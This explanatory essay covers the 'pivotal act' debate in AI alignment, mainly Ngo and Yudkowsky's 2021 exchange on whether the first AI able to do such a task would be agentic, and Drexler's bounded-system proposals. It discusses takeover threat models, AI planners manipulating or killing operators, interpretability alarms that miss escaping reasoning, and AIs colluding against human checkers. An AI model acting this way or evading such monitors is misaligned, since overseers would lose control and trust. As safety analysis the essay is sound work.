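# The first AI system able to do a pivotal task and the first one built and deployed for it

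## Two questions about the first system for a pivotal task

A pivotal task (or pivotal act) is a task that would change humanity's position on AI risk decisively and for the long term. The risk is that somebody builds an AI system powerful enough to end human civilisation and cannot control it. Permanently stopping everyone from building such a system would be a pivotal task, but a good safety paper or a treaty that lapsed after a year would not. The term is used in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. People who use it mostly assume that humans will need an AI system's help to complete such a task.

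An AI system that only answers questions or produces designs seems safer to trust with a pivotal task than one that acts on its own for weeks. Whether the safer kind could do the task is a technical question, but whether it will be the first kind built and deployed to do it also depends on money, convenience and developers' choices. The answers can differ. For example, a question-answering system might be within reach for years while every capable laboratory builds something else.

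### The case for a pivotal task

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why he thought such a task was necessary in a September 2021 written debate with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo, the transcript of which is Ngo and Yudkowsky. His argument starts with the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Once developers can scale AGI to dangerously superhuman levels, he expects that in the best case only very few actors will have it for the first 3 months to 2 years. Even this assumes that people have already solved a lot of social problems. While only a few actors have AGI, each can decide not to scale it to the point where it destroys the world, but he expects somebody to do so once too many have the code. He concludes that someone has to use an early AGI within that period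 for a feat that prevents this. If people could manage the feat without AGI, they could do it today, and he knows of no such act.

Yudkowsky's standing example is to "melt all GPUs". An AGI would design self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air and destroy the graphics processors on which developers train AI models. He adds, "I don't actually plan on doing that", and he thinks it a poor choice because the designers would have to get far too many details right for machines operating in the open world. He has another act in mind, for which an AGI would be easier to align, but he does not name it. He uses the GPU example for the purposes of argument, to show how powerful the act must be and how far it lies outside what mainstream politics (or even the effective altruism movement) would accept.

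The estimates of 3 months and 2 years are one man's judgement, and much depends on them. Someone who expects AGI to spread more slowly, or expects governments to step in, has less reason to think that a single act must settle the matter. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a one-year difference in when a system is deployed is half of the longer period and four times the shorter one.

### Agentic is not the same as general

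An agentic system pursues goals over many steps by choosing and taking actions in the world. A non-agentic system answers, predicts or designs when someone asks, but does not pursue outcomes. Systems also differ in generality. A narrow system is competent in one domain, while a general model is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task.

Generality and agency are separate properties, and all four combinations exist. A program that reads a chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia is narrow and non-agentic. A driverless taxi is also narrow, since it can only drive, but it is agentic because it makes thousands of decisions on the way to a destination and acts on each of them in traffic. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is the usual example of a general and non-agentic system. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo said that it could do a bunch of reasoning tasks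 "while still not being very agentic". A coding agent is both general and agentic. It is a language model that runs in a loop and uses a command line to edit files, run tests and try again until the program works.

Agency also comes in degrees. A chess engine seems agentic because it plans many moves ahead to win, but it acts only on a chessboard.

A non-agentic general model may be easy to make agentic. In *All of Ediz Ucar's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Alignment Forum, Ucar imagines a perfect oracle, a non-agentic system that only answers questions, and suggests that simple scaffolding could make it highly agentic. Scaffolding is ordinary code around a model. Here it might query the oracle for the best next step, carry the step out, report the result and query again. The same scaffolding would not make the X-ray program agentic, because the program would still only return probabilities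 of pneumonia. So a developer who wants a system to stay non-agentic gets some protection if the system is narrow, but has to rely on much more than the model's usual behavior if it is general.

### Ngo's question of 2022

Ngo returned to the subject in 2022, in comments on a LessWrong dialogue by a forum member who writes as Raemon. The dialogue, which paraphrases a real conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, starts from a list of every possible plan to cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Most of the plans that would work involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring them are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is simpler to specify if it ignores them. An oracle that searches this list and only prints what it finds will therefore tend to print dangerous plans. On this view, the danger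 comes from the search for a plan that works, whether or not the system that searches also acts.

Ngo responded by replacing curing cancer with other tasks. The argument clearly fails for winning a chess game against a grandmaster, since chess programs already do this and haven't killed anyone. He thought it very likely failed for writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, and guessed that it failed for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in mathematics. He was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. Between those last two he listed founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the USA and solving the alignment problem. The argument has the same structure for every task, so something else must determine where it begins to hold.

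One commenter proposed that safety depends on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably do it, whereas building a billion-dollar company is hard and closely connected to the real world. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the line between safe and unsafe tasks should fall there, rather than at tasks half as tricky or ten times as tricky. Another commenter argued that a powerful general AI would plausibly pursue goals the way people do. A person whose task was to play superb chess would get a copy of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rather than study chess, and would acquire resources for a harder goal.

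Ngo agreed with nearly all of that but said it missed his question, which was "how agentic the first AI that can do task X is", for a range of tasks X. He hoped that for some pivotal X the answer would be "not very". A highly intelligent and highly agentic AI will probably do undesirable things when given X, but it will probably do them when given almost any task, so its bad behaviour is very little evidence about what X requires. This seems right as far as it goes, because to learn whether X requires a dangerous AI, we have to look at the least dangerous AI that can do it.

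He also conceded in the thread that highly agentic versions of a system will complete the tasks better, though they aren't necessary for completing them very well. If he is right, this matters more for which system gets deployed than for which systems are possible, because a developer has a reason to pick the highly agentic version even when a less agentic one would be good enough.

The second commenter then tried to restate the question, asking whether the first AI able to do the task would be general, planning and motivated, or basic, narrow, "dumb" and boxed in. Ngo rejected "dumb" and "narrow". He did not expect any AI that does a lot of groundbreaking science to be narrow by the standards of the day. He hoped for a system with a strong comparative advantage in doing science rather than taking control of the world.

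Comparative advantage, a term from economics, means being better at one kind of task relative to another, and Ngo measures ability against human performance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system does chemistry at 20 times the level of a good human team, and political and military strategy at twice that level. It beats people at both, but its comparative advantage is in chemistry, by a factor of 20 / 2 = 10. If a pivotal task requires chemistry at exactly 20 times the human level, the first system to reach that level with the same factor of 10 would do strategy at twice the human level. If the factor were 40 instead, it would do strategy at 20 / 40 = 0.5 times the human level, worse than the people supervising it.

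If the task requires chemistry at 200 times the human level, even a system with a tenth of that ability in strategy would still be at 20 times the human level, and could perhaps seize control without any special talent for it. Ngo agreed that at some point systems are general and agentic enough that their comparative advantage no longer protects anyone. He disputed whether the first systems able to do a pivotal task would already be past that point. Yudkowsky thinks they would, because he sees intelligence and agency as very strongly linked. Ngo was less sure.

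Ngo added that agency is itself "not far off" a comparative advantage in taking over the world. This differs from agency in the sense of acting over many steps towards a goal. The driverless taxi does that all day, but it would be very bad at taking over the world. Defining agency as acting towards a goal is more useful for working out which system came first, because anyone can check whether a system takes actions, while its ability to take over the world is harder to test.

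### The Riemann analogy and its correction

Ngo used evolution to illustrate comparative advantage. Someone watching animals evolve might ask whether the first animals to take over the world would be able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Ngo answered that they would not, because human intelligence, though general, is geared more towards building civilisations than towards mathematics.

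Ben Pace, another commenter, objected to the word "able". Humans do have the ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis, in his opinion, and Ngo's point was really about the order in which they have done things. The better question was whether the first animals to take over the world "have already solved" it. Ngo agreed and edited his comment. Pace had excused himself for quibbling over semantics, but the change is a real one, from what a creature can do to what it did first. (His confidence that humans can do it is itself a guess, since nobody had produced a proof.)

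Another commenter thought that even the corrected question was not the most useful one. Perhaps humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis simply because they were not very interested in it. In that case the order reflects what people wanted, and we can infer little from it about which task is harder or better suited to human minds. History supports this to some extent, since nobody could have worked on the problem before 1859, and by then humans had long controlled most of the planet's surface.

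The commenter proposed comparing two sets of alternative histories. In one, solving the Riemann hypothesis is humanity's main goal, or one of its main goals. In the other, the main goal is taking over the world, and our own history may be close enough to count. The test compares the average date of the proof in the first set with the average date of the takeover in the second. This removes the effect of neglect. It also allows for a species that could take over the world but would never solve the Riemann hypothesis however hard it tried, as distinct from one that had not got round to solving it.

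The same commenter pointed out that, depending on what "taking over the world" means, arthropods may have done it long before humans, or plants before any animal. A date means little until we define what counts as completing the task, and "changing humanity's position decisively" is no clearer than "taking over the world".

### Possible dates and deployed dates

The same test works for AI systems, and it yields two dates for each type. The possible date is the earliest date at which a system of that type could do the task if a capable developer had made it a priority. The deployed date is the date at which somebody has in fact built such a system and put it to the task. Neglect pushes the deployed date back, and so does restraint, which is a developer's choice to limit a system's autonomy, access or release at a cost in capability or money. In years:

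deployed date = possible date + delay because nobody prioritised it + time held back by choice

The following figures are invented.

| System | Possible date | Delay from neglect | Held back by choice | Deployed date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 2030 | 3 years | 0 years | 2033 |
| Agentic | 2031 | 0 years | 1 year | 2032 |
| Agentic, with more restraint | 2031 | 0 years | 3 years | 2034 |

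The non-agentic system was possible a year before the agentic one but is deployed a year after it, because everybody was building agents. Commercial pressure would be one reason for that. If the agentic system's developer holds it back for three years instead of one, it is deployed in 2034, after the non-agentic system. If the developer holds it back for exactly two years, both systems are deployed in the same year. Earlier funding for the non-agentic system could also change the order. If that funding had cut its delay from three years to one, it would have been deployed in 2031, before the agentic system, even with the agentic system still held back for only one year.

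When there are several developers, one developer's waiting changes which type of system is deployed first only if the others also wait or are well behind. Suppose the developer in the last row waits until 2034, but a rival builds its own agentic system in 2032 and deploys it without waiting. The agentic system is then first again. Ucar raises this objection to building oracles to gain time, arguing that agentic systems will follow shortly because someone will make them even if you do not. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, replied that he did not disagree. A developer who avoids the kinds of training that produce agents may get none for a long time, but someone else will get them.

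Scaffolding shortens the gap further, since a rival with a powerful oracle already has most of what it needs to build an agent. A lead of a few months over the agentic version would hardly matter for an ordinary product, but it might be enough for a pivotal task if the task takes less time than that and completing it stops anyone from building the dangerous successor. Ucar's objection is much stronger against a pivotal task that takes ten years.

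Possible dates are hard to observe. A deployed date is usually public, and restraint sometimes is, when a developer announces a pause, although a company can also describe a late product as a cautious one. But even when restraint is known, an observer can see only the sum of the possible date and the delay from neglect. Suppose an observer sees the non-agentic system in the table deployed in 2033 and knows that nobody held it back. The system may have been possible in 2030 and neglected for three years, or it may have become possible only in 2033. More money would have brought the system sooner in the first case but made very little difference in the second.

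If a system does the task in 2033, its possible date was 2033 or earlier. If no system has done the task, that is almost no evidence about the possible date unless someone tried hard to build one. Once an agentic system has done the task, the main reason to build a non-agentic one for it disappears, so we may never get evidence of when a non-agentic one became possible. The definition also doesn't specify how much effort to assume, so the same system would have different possible dates for a capable developer with forty engineers and one with a national budget.

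Nobody has yet deployed a system for a pivotal task, so any real dates have to come from smaller tasks. The most informative cases are those in which a well-funded team made a task its priority, because the neglect term is then close to zero from the day the team started. Researchers can also take an agentic system that has done a task, remove its tools and loop, and test whether it can still do the task by only answering. If it can, a non-agentic system was possible by the day of the test.

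## The 2021 debate between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

On two days in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in a chat channel about whether an AI system could be capable enough for a pivotal task without being agentic enough to be dangerous. Yudkowsky asks readers of the transcript not to present any argument in it as his main one, because he was responding to Ngo's questions and would have answered someone with other doubts differently.

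### Research with less agency

Ngo agreed that it would be very hard to align an arbitrarily capable AI. He was more hopeful than Yudkowsky partly because he expected AIs to do most of the work at some point, and he proposed a pivotal task of that kind, to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over a long time. He thought AIs would probably become strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at tasks such as alignment research, before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power.

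Ngo argued that a system trained mostly to make predictions would by default lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. Humans have that machinery because their ancestors had to keep themselves alive all day, not just solve maths problems. Humans also inherit very little knowledge because the genome can hold only so much, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew. Ngo argued that this made individual humans more agentic and better at novel tasks than they would otherwise be. Yudkowsky accepted both points. Developers can train a neural network without putting it under either pressure.

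Ngo added that evolution optimised human brains very little for science and a good deal for gaining power over other people. If so, it should be significantly easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky replied that this was broadly true, but that Ngo would overestimate how much easier it was until he knew what the two abilities have in common. Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite error, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much quicker to assume that any creature that can see can also hear.

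Yudkowsky did not accept alignment research as the pivotal task, however. He thought it would take an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing nanosystems, which he called lethally dangerous. He argued that anyone able to run such an AI safely could first do some other pivotal task that requires less alignment. Ngo had been treating alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem, and Yudkowsky replied that it resembles one only in that it involves some science.

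### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky argued that problems people consider safe often have the same underlying form as problems they consider dangerous. One function takes an action or a design and gives its result, a second function scores that result, and solving the problem means finding an input whose result scores high. Proving a theorem and winning a war both fit this description.

He compared the situation to an AI that drives red cars. Its developer can try to train it to refuse to drive blue cars. But leaving blue cars out of the training won't make an AI that is very good at driving red cars unable to drive blue ones, because what it learns about steering and braking applies to cars of any colour. He expected that an AI that became very good at research, and learned to do it in a sufficiently general way, would likewise be able to take over the world even if it had never been trained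 to.

Human history gives the analogy some support. People have a visual cortex but no cortex for designing cars, yet they can design cars. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the genes it selected also enabled their descendants to build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky also cited GPT-3. In 2008 he had debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected developers to have to train AI separately in many specific domains. GPT-3 later generalised across domains with a simpler architecture than even Yudkowsky had argued for.

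Ngo thought GPT-3 supported Yudkowsky against Hanson, but he also counted it against Yudkowsky, since it could reason a fair amount without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised an enormous number of shallow patterns, which is very unlike how humans think. He suspected that adding more layers to it would never produce a true AGI, because it was not agentic in Ngo's sense. GPT-3 is weak evidence for either man's view. It showed that one model can cover many subjects, but it was not good enough at any science to show whether a system that excels at one also becomes agentic.

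The analogy also doesn't show how similar two particular tasks are. Chemistry and political strategy might differ as little as red and blue paint, or as much as driving and sailing. Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining to anyone what science and taking over the world have in common, and he suspected that people need to work through exercises to see it. He may be right, but this gives a reader who hasn't done the exercises little reason to change their mind.

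Yudkowsky claimed that the first good driver of red cars that training finds will probably be able to drive blue ones too. He never claimed that an AI that could drive only red cars was impossible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he said, people could build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. When Ngo paraphrased him as saying that an AI for these difficult tasks "will need" a very general search, Yudkowsky objected that almost nothing is necessary for every possible design. He had already reminded Ngo that much of his own concern was about what happens first rather than what can be done in principle. So they were arguing largely about which systems would come first, even when they talked about what was possible.

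### The ABC conjecture

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He imagined training a system in which one part sets theorems for another to prove, and he expected it to get far beyond human level without acquiring goals about the real world.

Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical in which aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as humans give them a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture. This conjecture in number theory is roughly the claim that when a + b = c for whole numbers with no common factor, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. Yudkowsky thought the aliens' offer would create a plausible, though not certain, way to save the world. Developers could try to build a system that learns a huge number of fairly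 shallow proof patterns by playing against itself, then uses them to search very deeply for a proof. The system would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but it might not need that understanding to find the proof.

Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematicians pursue goals, since they prove smaller theorems on the way to bigger ones. A shallow system would need something to direct its search, such as the outer program of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, but that outer program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He said it would plausibly be much easier to build a mathematician that was superhuman at formal proof "but not agentic". He added that if anyone showed him a pivotal task that consisted only of proving a theorem, he would switch to that line of research at once.

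This was the clearest agreement of the debate, and it came from the more pessimistic side. But Ngo had in mind something more, an AI that understands mathematics, and perhaps some other sciences, more deeply than humans do, but not everything else. The bargain also makes the AI's task unusually easy, because the aliens want only the proof. A program can check it, and nobody has to understand it or use it to build anything. Yudkowsky saw no significant overlap between supplying such a proof and helping to solve alignment.

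### From mathematics to science

Ngo guessed that one difference was that people have to understand and judge a scientific result, while a machine can verify a formal proof. Yudkowsky agreed and added that a scientist comes up with hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model the real world. It would often have to design experiments too, which is a form of planning because it means searching for a set-up whose consequences will differ depending on which hypothesis is true.

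Ngo thought these were matters of degree. He said that some physics equations are barely distinguishable from maths problems, and that a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider is very different from the sights and sounds a person receives through their body. Yudkowsky granted that an AI which only studied data it had no part in collecting might be less dangerous than one that ran experiments, but he couldn't think of a pivotal task that such an AI could do. When Ngo said that good science requires far less influence over the world than running a company, Yudkowsky replied that the amount of influence matters less than the abilities needed to have it. He gave the example that people in the 16th century would have found it hardly easier to make one mRNA vaccine than a hundred million.

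Ngo also described how a less agentic AI scientist might work. Developers train it on experiments that last a few hours or days, and it becomes very good at finding patterns in the results. When they run it for a week or a month, it forgets what it is doing because they never trained it to have a long memory. Yudkowsky said that limiting an AI's attention span was among the obvious tactics he would use for a pivotal task, though he didn't think such tactics made the task safe. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and a hundredfold increase would have surprised him only a little. With increases that large, a system trained on two-day experiments might stay coherent for 20 or 200 days, which considerably weakens Ngo's proposal if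 the pivotal task is short.

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky compared two accounts of how discoveries happen. In one, a scientist deliberately pursues goals, choosing hypotheses and working out how to test them. In the other, discovery depends more on flashes of insight, which come from pattern-matching that has little to do with how the insight will be used. Yudkowsky said that the first account was true and the second false. He argued that insights come to people who are looking in the right sort of place, and that past successes and failures have trained even those who search purely by intuition. Ngo conceded that the first account was probably more accurate for human scientists, but suspected this was because evolution had not optimised humans much for science. He contrasted science with sport, for which evolution has optimised people heavily. There, a coach can say what to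 practise, but the player relies almost entirely on trained intuitions.

If science could work like that, a person could be the coach. Ngo had suggested in the first debate that people might help less general AIs achieve much more by filling in the gaps. A pivotal task would then need a non-agentic system and a competent team, which is less demanding than needing a system that could do everything alone.

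### A planner that never acts

Ngo then asked about a system that makes plans far better than any human's and only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world. If a superintelligence designs a nanomachine, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the DNA sequence to a laboratory itself or a person retypes it into an email.

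Ngo refined the idea so that the planner would receive a hypothetical situation and a goal, and return a plan that would work in that situation. Yudkowsky thought that such a system, if anyone could build it, would be somewhat less dangerous than one that was trying to change the actual world. But he said it was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the dangerous system, because someone could give it the actual world as its hypothetical without changing anything inside it. Ucar later made a similar point about scaffolding and oracles.

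Nate Soares, who moderated, tried to explain in his notes why a good plan could be dangerous wherever it came from. He imagined a plan for founding a technology company that succeeds almost every time someone follows it. It would need ways to handle whatever went wrong, including very good methods for finding and exploiting competitors' weak points. A plan that saves the world would need even more ability to correct its course, and people who try to stop it halfway would be another obstacle to reaching the goal. Developers would want a plan that overcomes every obstacle except them, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

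Ngo asked whether training could get a planner to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI that designs nanosystems and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that it never finished the thought. Ngo had also proposed letting the system output only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky said he could easily build an agent that very safely outputs "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He saw the danger in the part of a plan that people need from an AI, which is the part that was too hard for them to work out themselves.

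Yudkowsky's replies are much stronger as arguments that a planner would be unsafe than that it would be impossible. If a planner and an agent are nearly the same inside, as he argues, a planner could do a pivotal task at about the same time as an agent, provided that people could carry out its plans fast enough. Ngo's argument requires a gap, with the less agentic system able to do the task first.

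### The village idiot, Einstein and weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky usually regards the gap in intelligence between a "village idiot" and Einstein as very small compared with the full range of possible minds, but he made an exception here. If an AGI had reached the village idiot's level by training only on subjects like mathematics, and Ngo was right about what went on inside it, he thought people could probably get some outputs from it without destroying the world. He was more worried about an AGI at Einstein's level. He noted that John von Neumann applied his intelligence beyond mathematics and science, had opinions about politics, and helped develop the theory of utility functions.

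In the later conversation, Ngo used the same gap between the village idiot and Einstein against Yudkowsky. The village idiot is already generally intelligent and has much the same kind of brain as Einstein. Ngo argued that if AIs overtook the village idiot at scientific research before anyone built AGI, it would be a strange coincidence for the research ability of these less general AIs to reach its limit somewhere between the two people. Yudkowsky accepted that the gap was a little wider than he used to think, since Go programs had taken a couple of years to go from professional level to beating the world's best. But he suspected that AIs without much general intelligence would reach their limit below the village idiot, which avoids the coincidence but is a fairly bold prediction.

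How capable an AI must be depends on the task. Yudkowsky thought it must be noticeably better than a human at designing nanosystems, because otherwise he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do the job without it. Ngo mentioned two tasks that might require less. An AI could help monitor every potential AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together without each fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could produce arguments and demonstrations that frightened the world's leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky answered that the monitoring was either politically impossible or too weak to last once the know-how had spread. He thought arguments that compelling would amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to try to align an AI. His general complaint about weakened systems was that safety alone isn't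 enough, since a rock is perfectly safe but somebody would still have to know how to save the world with it.

In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky turned this complaint into a flat claim that no weak pivotal act exists. An AI too weak to be dangerous would have to be able to carry out such an act, and the act would have to prevent every other AGI from destroying the world. It would also have to be something people can't already do themselves.

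Much of the argument depends on the last condition. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky after Ngo did, mentioned that AI could help people in his field review the literature. Yudkowsky replied, in the transcript "Shah and Yudkowsky", that if this were enough to save the world, people should be trying to spend at least $50 million on it that very day. This is a good test for tasks that money can speed up, but a poor one when the obstacle is the number of skilled people. For example, a project that takes 20,000 years of expert work (an invented figure) and has to finish within two years needs 10,000 experts, and nobody can train that many in time. Enough copies of a safe AI that was only as good as those experts might finish it. The claim that no weak pivotal act exists therefore holds only if no such project is pivotal, which neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky examined in detail.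 Ngo said that he was less of an expert on geopolitics and preferred to discuss how minds work.

### "Thus, the one we will first build"

In November 2021 Shah drafted a summary of the first debate for the Alignment Newsletter and emailed it to Ngo and Yudkowsky for correction. In Shah's summary, Yudkowsky argued that an AI that either destroys or saves the world must produce plans with an enormous impact, and that the simplest way to get such plans, "and thus, the one we will first build", is a system that forecasts what might happen, weighs the consequences and looks for ways around obstacles.

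In his emailed reply, Yudkowsky objected to Shah's phrase "main argument". Shah had written that catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain the goals of the AI's plans, and Yudkowsky asked him to say instead that it should be expected "by default". He also denied it was even plausible that a narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans and stay safe, which he likened to asking for water that isn't wet. He did not object to the clause about what people will build first. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, but he had told Ngo something similar in September, when he said that the first AGI people become able to build is liable to work in "easier and simpler ways". He seems to have accepted the inference as a tendency, though nothing in the exchange shows that he accepted it as a rule.

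Inferring that the simplest system will be the first one built requires further assumptions. One is that the system is simple in the relevant sense. A mind might be short to describe but hard for training to find, because training improves a network in small steps and keeps whatever helps along the way. Yudkowsky made this point himself about natural selection, which optimised humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures with no explicit desire to do so. GPT-3 is another example. Its training objective was simple, but by his account the result was a mass of shallow patterns.

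Another condition is that developers put comparable effort into the alternatives, since they may build a simple design after a complicated one if they neglect it. The inference also requires that no weaker system does the pivotal task in the meantime, which is the point Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Even if these conditions hold, the inference only covers which system is built first, because developers could still hold back from deploying it.

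Shah and Yudkowsky then discussed debate, a training method for which effort and efficiency matter a great deal. As Shah described it, two copies of a network answer the same question and argue about it, and a human judge rewards the one with the better answer. Training starts with easy questions, such as simple theorems and matters of fact, moves on to ones like whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and ends with what to do next to carry out a pivotal act. In the basic version, which Shah called stupidly inefficient, the networks work only with text and have to learn about the physical world from human feedback.

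Yudkowsky imagined a competitor called Living Zero, a more complicated descendant of DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero that never stops learning. He did not expect text-only versions of GPT-5 to be "very good at designing nanosystems while Living Zero is ending the world". Shah thought that training on text would eventually produce the deep reasoning required, but he agreed that his inefficient version was not competitive. Both men therefore expected a system that only answers questions to lose to an agentic rival, even though Shah thought it might eventually do the task. The system's disadvantage had little to do with complexity, since the debate method can be explained in a few sentences.

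Shah nevertheless remained more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He agreed that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences, and that people will eventually build AIs that produce such plans. But he thought that various precautions raise the level of intelligence at which an AI becomes fatal, perhaps past the level needed for a pivotal act. For example, on an invented scale, a pivotal act might need an AI at level 60. An AI that carries out its own plans might become fatal at level 40, while one that only states plans might not become fatal until level 70, because below that level the people carrying out a bad plan would notice where it was leading. An AI that only states plans would then be both useful and survivable between levels 60 and 70.

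Yudkowsky's answer was, in effect, that the third number cannot be higher than the first. He asked people to picture an actual plan, such as megabytes of instructions for machinery that places trillions of atoms, and said that no human could check it. That argument is persuasive for nanotechnology, but it does not automatically apply to a pivotal task whose output people can check, if one exists.

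### Predictions for later systems

The two views do make different predictions, although fewer than the length of the debate might suggest.

| Development | Ngo's expectation | Yudkowsky's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI proves theorems at a superhuman level without agency | Likely | Plausible |
| An AI does original science but cannot pursue goals for long | Likely for a time | Unlikely among the first such systems |
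| An AI makes decisive progress on alignment and is still safe | Likely enough to plan for | Not plausible |
| Time from roughly human-level AGI to AGI that could destroy the world | Very uncertain | Less than 5 years |

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed least about mathematics, which both expected to be doable with shallower thinking than the rest of science. Ngo forecast that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", with some new techniques. Yudkowsky had the same sense, but he thought mathematics was perhaps not as shallow as Go and noted that, as of 2021, machines had mastered Go but not mathematics. A superhuman theorem prover that did not seek power would therefore be good news on either view, but weak evidence for Ngo's view over Yudkowsky's.

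Science separates them more. Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable, correct science papers, and his answer for GPT-5 was "still largely 'nope'". He was talking about GPT-3's architecture with more layers and more training. He told Shah that his predictions might not apply if developers changed the architecture enough to get deeper reasoning, even if they kept the name, but that such a system would have the same dangers as Living Zero. A correct paper from a later model could count against his forecast about shallow systems, or it could show that the model was no longer shallow. To tell which, we would have to test whether the model's ability to pursue goals had grown along with its ability to do science.

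They had trouble agreeing on easier tests. Ngo suggested giving people at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that the comparison would be unfair because GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook. A model getting a paper through peer review would not impress him either, since MIT students had already got computer-generated nonsense accepted. He thought a model might one day hold its own in an argument with an economics professor by recombining points it had read, and still be unable to do science.

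Yudkowsky also expected commercial incentives to make matters worse. He thought skills like theorem proving would generalise relatively slowly to taking over the world, but profitable skills, and every skill he could think of that would save the world, seemed "much more problematic". Ngo expected early AGIs to create great wealth and many useful scientific advances. He also expected the world to take the prospect of AGI much more seriously by then, and people to keep finding cleverer ways to use narrow systems. If Ngo is right, there should be a period in which AIs do valuable original research but are still poor at looking after their own interests. On Yudkowsky's view, this period should be short or absent, and most likely to appear in mathematics.

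## A system confined to one science: the nanotechnology proposal and AlphaFold

If a pivotal task needs an AI that is extremely good at one science, developers could try to keep the AI ignorant of everything else. Yudkowsky outlined such a system in 2022, in a comment on a LessWrong post by Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written several books on nanotechnology (machines built from individual molecules). Yudkowsky thought the system would probably fail, but considered it much safer than the arrangement Drexler was defending.

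### An AI that thinks only about nanotechnology

Yudkowsky would build a single AGI that thinks about nanotechnology and one application of it, the pivotal task he declines to name. The developers would try to make it corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. The AGI must not think about AI design, its programmers or any other minds.

Yudkowsky suggests two safeguards. The AI would start with no knowledge of the forbidden subjects, and an alarm would go off if it began to reason about them anyway. The AI might do so because a system intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology could also work out that somebody built it. The alarm would depend on tools for reading an AI's internal workings, and he expects those tools to be imperfect.

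If the alarm goes off, he wants the developers to shut down that whole course of research. If they stop only the offending train of thought and carry on, "you just die as soon as the 20th such train of thought escapes detection". Suppose, for illustration, that the alarm catches 95% of these trains of thought. The chance that it catches 20 in a row is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so developers who carry on after each alarm will probably miss at least one of the 20. If they stop at the first alarm, the only risk is the 5% chance that it misses the first one.

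Yudkowsky's AGI could think about almost anything, and its developers only try to keep it to one subject. A program for reading chest X-rays doesn't need an alarm, because it is too narrow to think about its programmers. The AGI's breadth fits Yudkowsky's view in the debate with Ngo that an AI good enough at one difficult science will be able to do other difficult things too.

### Drexler's bounded systems

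Drexler's post argued that developers who use several superintelligent AIs to check one another can choose conditions that make it difficult for the AIs to collude against humans. Many people in AI safety had assumed such collusion was inevitable. Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly. Drexler would use many dissimilar AIs, restrict what passes between them, and have some of them look for faults in the others' answers. Each would answer one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones. A deceptive answer would then get through only if every critic went along with it.

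In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had already described how such systems could do engineering. One component discusses with clients what they want to build, and another turns the conversation into a technical specification. The core of the system generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the specification and tries again. Other AIs help screen the results and compare competing designs before anyone builds them. No component has the job of improving itself or bringing about a particular state of the world. A single agent would have to do the same work internally, so Drexler sees little to gain from combining the components.

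He also proposed a way to stop an AI adviser from manipulating its clients. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it and has a 50% chance of being followed, while plan B is worth 8 and has a 90% chance. An AI that aims for results prefers B, because 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5, and it can do better still by making either plan more persuasive. If it instead aims for the best result assuming the client follows the plan, it prefers A and gains nothing from persuasion. This partly answers the worry about Ngo's planner that never acts, but the plan itself could still be harmful in a way nobody notices. Drexler also expected competition to favour AIs whose advice is appealing rather than good.

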